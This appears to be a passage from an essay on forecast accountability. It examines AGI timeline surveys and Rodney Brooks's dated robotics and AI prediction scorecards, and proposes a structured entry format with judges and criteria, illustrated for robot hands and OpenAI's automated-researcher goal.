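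A journalist could use this survey to support an earlier or a later date. "No earlier than 2028" has a 90% chance of being right if the event is AI being able to do every task, and "no earlier than 2038" has the same chance if it is AI being able to do every occupation. The survey's 50% dates for these events also moved 13 and 48 years closer between 2022 and 2023, which suggests that the distant dates in particular were never firm. Respondents face no consequences for such shifts, because the survey publishes group results and most of the dates are decades away.

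### A median of 2050, on one condition

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that answers new questions about AI every month. In the round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert predicted AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

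To get the overall chance by a given year, a reader has to multiply the two numbers:

| By the year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the panel's figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and "no earlier than 2051" has a 60% chance of being right. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50 / 80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years later than the headline date.

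This is approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians and may come from different people. An exact figure would require multiplying each panellist's two answers before taking the median. The superforecasters on the panel also gave 80% and had a conditional median of 2047, which implies a 40% chance by that year.

The condition matters most for sceptics. Someone who gives AGI only a 20% chance before 2100 could still name 2050 as the conditional median, since that is when he would expect it if it came. His overall chance by 2050 would be 10%, and he would have no unconditional median before 2100. The median expert would report the same year, but thinks AGI by 2050 is four times as likely as the sceptic does.

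Panellists are also forecasting a vote, because the question is when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If AGI arrives in 2045 and the panel takes three years to agree, the right answer is 2048. The institute can at least check a vote, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows how easily readers can confuse a vote with the event itself. For an earlier question, the same panel estimated what share of the 2030 panel would say that progress had been "rapid", and the write-up treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording and maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

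The definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same post gives a different definition, based on top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Both are far harder to meet than Metaculus's four tests, so most of the 22-year gap between the medians of 2028 and 2050 may reflect the definitions rather than disagreement about the speed of progress.

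Nobody will be able to check the 2050 date for a long time, but the panel also makes forecasts that can be checked within a year or so. In the same round, it predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the predicted increase had happened with more than seven months left. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* had already reported that results on AI benchmarks were outpacing most of the panel's near-term forecasts. If the panel is also underestimating progress towards AGI, 2050 is too late, though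 a benchmark score can rise quickly without AI mastering 90% of the work in every office job.

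## A version of the format that could hold AI forecasters to account

To hold a forecaster to account, readers need a public record with a date on it, a test written before the outcome, a stated level of confidence, somebody other than the author to decide, and a schedule for looking back. Brooks's practice compares with this list as follows:

| What accountability needs | What Brooks does |
|---|---|
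| A public, dated record | Yes, though one date has changed without a note |
| A test fixed in advance | In some rows, such as electric-car sales |
| Stated confidence | No percentages |
| An outside decider | No |
| A schedule of review | Yes, every 1 January |

Brooks deserves credit for more than the two clear passes. His original list, *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), is still on his blog with 90 comments under it, including those from readers who disagreed. He also reports failures that could not have lowered his score. In January 2026 he wrote that the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which none of his predictions covered, had taken him by surprise. It had flown 46 times in its first eight years and had reached a total of 582 launches eight years later.

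The format is also easy to understand. The Los Angeles Times explained all three labels in one sentence. Under the January 2019 scorecard, a reader posted his own list, with a month-long demonstration of nuclear fusion NET 2040, a new generation of nuclear power NET 2017 and much denser energy storage in "2025". His list also repeated faults of the format, since the second date had already passed and the last had no label.

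Brooks expresses his confidence in words rather than percentages. He gives three arguments that today's methods will not soon give robots skilful hands: companies are collecting the wrong data, they are trying to learn the wrong thing, and learning may be the wrong approach altogether. He is confident about the first two for at least the next ten years but admits that the third "may not hold up". Since he can rank his arguments this way, he could probably put a rough percentage on a date.

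Brooks's most complete forecast was partly a joke. After Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis for 2020, Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every one on the road at the end of that year. Brooks reported in January 2021 that there were none and that both men had had "complete confidence" in that number. The forecast had a number, a deadline, a level of confidence and a penalty, and lacked only an outside judge and a definition of a robotaxi.

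### One date that moved

The one flaw in the record is that the predicted date of the first driverless taxi service changed from NET 2022 to NET 2021. The January 2019, 2020 and 2021 scorecards keep the original date, and the change first appears in January 2022.

Each year Brooks copied the tables from the previous scorecard, and he probably took the date from the row two lines above, for a driverless freeway lane, which has NET 2021. He still graded by the original date. In January 2021 he marked the freeway lane as correct but left the taxi row open. He closed it a year later, on the first day that NET 2022 could count as correct.

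Moving Brooks's date a year earlier would change his score only if the grader counts the service that Waymo opened near Phoenix in 2019 as the predicted event. At 90% confidence, his quantile penalty would then fall by 0.9, because he would miss by one year less.

Brooks (2019), in *predictions scorecard*, properly disclosed another correction, to a typing error in the row about taxis in Cambridgeport and Greenwich Village. A dated list of changes would disclose corrections to every row. Keeping one master table would also help, since copying by hand leaves old text behind. In January 2021 he announced his first prediction that was too pessimistic, but the colour key in the same post still read "No Tomato dates yet" (tomato was his shade of red).

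### Five predictions about whether

The five predictions that Brooks made in March 2025 are a step away from accountability. These are their main claims, with an outcome that would count against each:

| Subject | Main claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | The successful ones will imitate physical systems directly, like analogue computers | A general-purpose digital machine in profitable use |
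| Self-driving cars | Waymo and Zoox will determine whether the cars succeed or are abandoned in the US | A third company succeeds |
| Humanoid robots | Dexterity will remain "pathetic" beyond 2036, and walking robots will stay unsafe near people without new mechanical systems | A robot hand close to a human one, or a safe walking robot of today's type |
| Neural computation | Researchers will have several candidates to replace today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner by 2036 | A clear winner, or no candidates |
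| Large language models | Tracing outputs to data, and mechanisms that box the models in, will be key to good products | Good products that have neither |

All five predictions could turn out wrong, but for most of them people would disagree about whether they had. Neither the success nor the closure of Waymo and Zoox would refute the prediction about cars, because Brooks says only that the outcome depends on them. The prediction about quantum computers depends largely on what counts as "successful". Although Brooks says the five are about whether things will happen, two of them contain a date.

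His reasoning is often easier to test than his predictions. Much online security relies on large numbers being hard to factor, but a good enough digital quantum computer could factor them quickly. Brooks notes that such machines factored a 4-bit number in 2001 and had reached 35 bits by late 2024, a gain of 31 bits in 23 years. The smallest keys he mentions have 1,024 bits. He estimates that reaching that size at this rate could take another 500 years, though his own figures give about 730. He could have predicted that no digital quantum computer will factor a 1,024-bit key before 2036, which a single public demonstration by then would disprove.

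Promoters' predictions are sometimes easier to check. Brooks cites the chief executive of a humanoid robot company, who says the robots will be in 10% of American homes by 2030. Brooks finds this absurd, since no technology has ever spread so fast. But a household survey could settle it, which is not true of a prediction that robots' dexterity will be "pathetic".

### The amended entry

A date bracket can keep its plain sentence and still meet all five requirements if a fuller entry stands behind it. Seven fields are enough:

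| Field | What the forecaster writes |
|---|---|
| Event | One sentence that a stranger can understand |
| Criterion | What somebody must observe, and what does not count |
| Data source | Where the judge will look |
| Dates | The days before which he puts 10%, 50% and 90% of the probability |
| No event | The chance that it has not happened by a closing date |
| Judge | A named person or organisation, and a successor |
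| Changed definitions | Which meaning applies if people start using a word differently |

The whole list also needs a yearly review date and a log of changes.

The 10% and 90% dates work as a NET and a BY, each held with 90% confidence. The 50% date is the best estimate, which most of Brooks's rows lack. A forecaster who gives all three dates can't present a limit as an estimate, or the reverse, once he knows the outcome.

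A forecaster's stated chance that nothing will happen by the closing date has to agree with his other dates. If that chance is 25%, only 75% of his probability lies before closing, so his 90% date must come later or may not exist, and he should write "after closing". A judge can check this on the day of publication. For flying cars, a stated percentage would also replace Brooks's comment that there was "a real possibility" of no sale by 2050.

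Brooks came close to writing a criterion for driverless taxis in January 2021, when he listed nine questions for reporters to ask the companies. They include whether a remote employee can stop the car or give it a point to steer towards, whether another car follows it, whether it runs in very bad weather and whether passengers can change their destination. If he had attached the answers he required to each taxi row, a judge would have known which kinds of remote help disqualify a service. He would still have added these conditions three years after making the predictions, so the log would need to show the date he added them.

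If a word changes its meaning, the judge should base the main verdict on the original meaning and apply any second reading to every row that uses the word. A forecaster who wants to make a prediction using the new meaning can publish a new entry.

The choice of judge matters just as much for forecasters who expect rapid progress. The AI Futures Project, whose members do, has graded its own scenario, "AI 2027". Forecasters who grade themselves may be tempted to favour their own side, sceptics by rejecting a system that meets their description and enthusiasts by accepting one that falls short. The temptation is strongest when the description is loose. The two camps could instead grade each other's entries against the written criteria and send only the disagreements to a third person. When they agree, readers would have more reason to trust the verdict than a forecaster's own grade.

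### Robot hands after 2036

It is hard to tell when Brooks's prediction about humanoid robots ends. It reads, "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." *Deployment at scale takes decades* (Brooks, 2025) introduced it as one of five predictions for the next ten years, through 1 January 2036. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026), a copy on the website of his company Robust.AI, gives the period as 2026 through 2035. In July 2026 Brooks promised to discuss the predictions every year until 1 January 2037. An excellent robot hand that went on sale in June 2036 would contradict the prediction's wording but fall outside the ten years.

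It is just as unclear what counts as dexterous. Brooks adds that deployed dexterity may "improve markedly" within the decade and still be pathetic. His 2018 prediction put dexterous hands between 2030 and 2040. If both predictions use the same standard, he now expects them between 2037 and 2040. If not, a hand sold in 2033 could count as dexterous under the 2018 prediction and still be pathetic under the new one.

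Here is one way to rewrite the claim. The dates from 2037 onwards and all the other numbers are illustrations, and Brooks has endorsed none of them as his own forecast:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A robot on general sale handles everyday objects about as well as an adult |
| Criterion | Using one hand and no remote control, it finds a named object by touch in a closed bag, and it picks up five small objects and puts them down one at a time while holding the rest. It succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts at each task and takes at most twice as long as a typical adult |
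| Data source | Filmed tests of a robot that the judge has bought or rented |
| Dates | 10%: 1 January 2037. 50%: 1 January 2046. 90%: after closing |
| No event | 25% by 1 January 2060 |
| Judge | A named university laboratory with no stake in a robot company, and a second one in reserve |
| Changed definitions | A "hand" has jointed fingers. Suction cups do not count, whatever their makers call them |

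The two tasks come from Brooks, who complained in January 2026 that humanoid companies had shown no videos of robots grasping things they cannot see, or handling several small objects at once with one hand. He also objected that the grasping in their videos was painfully slow and that people remotely controlled the robots at live demonstrations. He published these complaints before any robot could pass the test, so he would find it hard to call the test unfair later.

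This entry would prevent arguments about whether the prediction ends in 2035, 2036 or later. It would also rule out remote control and edited videos, and separate the date Brooks is nearly sure of from the date he expects. If he is 98% sure that robot hands will stay poor until 2037, his 10% date belongs some years later, and the entry would show how many.

A company could still build a robot that does these two tasks well and little else, much as programs passed the Winograd test without common sense. The judge could keep a few extra tasks secret, but then the forecaster wouldn't know exactly what they were predicting. People may also disagree about whether a robot that costs $500,000 is on general sale, so a real entry would need a maximum price.

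### An automated AI researcher by March 2028

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is worded like a BY prediction, but it is a target, and a company can sensibly aim for a date it has only a 30% chance of meeting if the goal is valuable enough. Missing the date would not be a forecasting error if OpenAI had put its chances at 30%, but it would count heavily against the company's judgement if it had been 90% sure.

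"By March" is ambiguous in the same way as Brooks's "BY 2031". The job title is a bigger problem, because it could describe programs that might arrive years apart: one that carries out experiments people have designed, one that takes a question and returns a finished paper, or one that also decides which questions are worth asking.

The following entry takes the middle meaning and the last day of March. The numbers are again illustrations and do not come from OpenAI:

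| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI system does the work of a professional AI researcher, from a question to a finished paper |
| Criterion | The judges set ten new questions that would each take a skilled researcher about three months. The system plans and runs the experiments and writes the papers, with no human help after the start. Outside reviewers find at least seven of the papers sound and original |
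| Data source | The papers, the reviews and complete records of what the system and its operators did |
| Dates | 10%: 1 April 2027. 50%: 1 April 2028. 90%: 1 January 2032 |
| No event | 5% by 1 January 2035 |
| Judge | Three people: one whom OpenAI chooses, one whom a well-known sceptic chooses, and a third whom those two choose |
| Changed definitions | OpenAI's own definition on the day of publication stays in the entry, and any later definition gets a new entry |

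These dates assume an even chance of meeting the March 2028 deadline. If OpenAI considered success nearly certain, 1 April 2028 would become the 90% date and the other two dates would be earlier. Readers would then know how confident OpenAI was, and OpenAI could not meet the deadline by giving the title to a system that only runs other people's experiments.

The entry doesn't solve a harder problem, which is how the judges would get access to the system. Brooks's judge can buy a robot, but OpenAI may keep its best research system internal and treat the records as trade secrets. The judges would then have to take the company's word, as passengers did when they assumed that nobody was helping their taxi. One solution is to count the event only once the judges have tested the system. Until then, the company's claim would be published beside their verdict. This could date the arrival too late,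 which favours sceptics, but it gives a company that wants the credit a reason to give the judges access.

Reviewers will also disagree about which papers are original, and results on three-month projects may not predict results on longer ones. Because the judges set the questions, a system could succeed without being able to choose good questions itself. Anyone who considers that ability the most important part of research would need a different entry, probably with later dates.

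### What the longer form costs

Rewriting all 43 rows of the 2018 list would mean filling in 301 fields, and Brooks has already found much shorter tables unwieldy. By early 2022 his column of yearly updates was "getting very long and skinny". He later removed the old comments and started again, so readers who want them have to go back to the 2023 scorecard. In July 2026 he cut the tables once more to make them easier to read on a small device. A forecaster can keep the full detail without a crowded table by publishing one line, such as "Skilful robot hands: no earlier than 2037 (90%)", and linking it to the full entry.

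Percentages can also make a guess look like a measurement. In his 2018 post Brooks wrote that AI was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence, then admitted, "I made up those percentages and can not really justify them." He apologised in case he had inflated them tenfold. He might well feel the same about a 50% date for robot hands. But the year in a plain NET is also a guess, and leaving out the percentage only hides how unsure the forecaster is. Rounding helps, because dates to the nearest five years are probably as exact as anyone can justify for events decades away.

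The drawback that is hardest to estimate is how many experts would refuse to take part. An entry like the ones above requires negotiating with a judge who may have to serve for decades, whereas a blog post with a few dates takes an afternoon. When a reader asked Brooks in 2019 why his list had nothing on energy, he replied that he had no expertise in predicting it. If careful experts stayed away for fear of a bad score and only overconfident ones took part, readers could end up worse informed than they are now. But the bettors who agreed on exams, judges and replacement rules show that some people will accept detailed terms when they care about the disagreement.

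A forecaster can limit all three drawbacks by using the full entry only for predictions whose outcome people are likely to dispute. Predictions about robot hands and automated researchers first need a criterion and a judge, because nobody can score a date for an event that graders can't recognise. Brooks's prediction about electric cars needed much less, because a judge could score it almost entirely from sales figures. He could have written "NET 2027 (90%)" and added the year in which he actually expected electric cars to reach 30% of sales.
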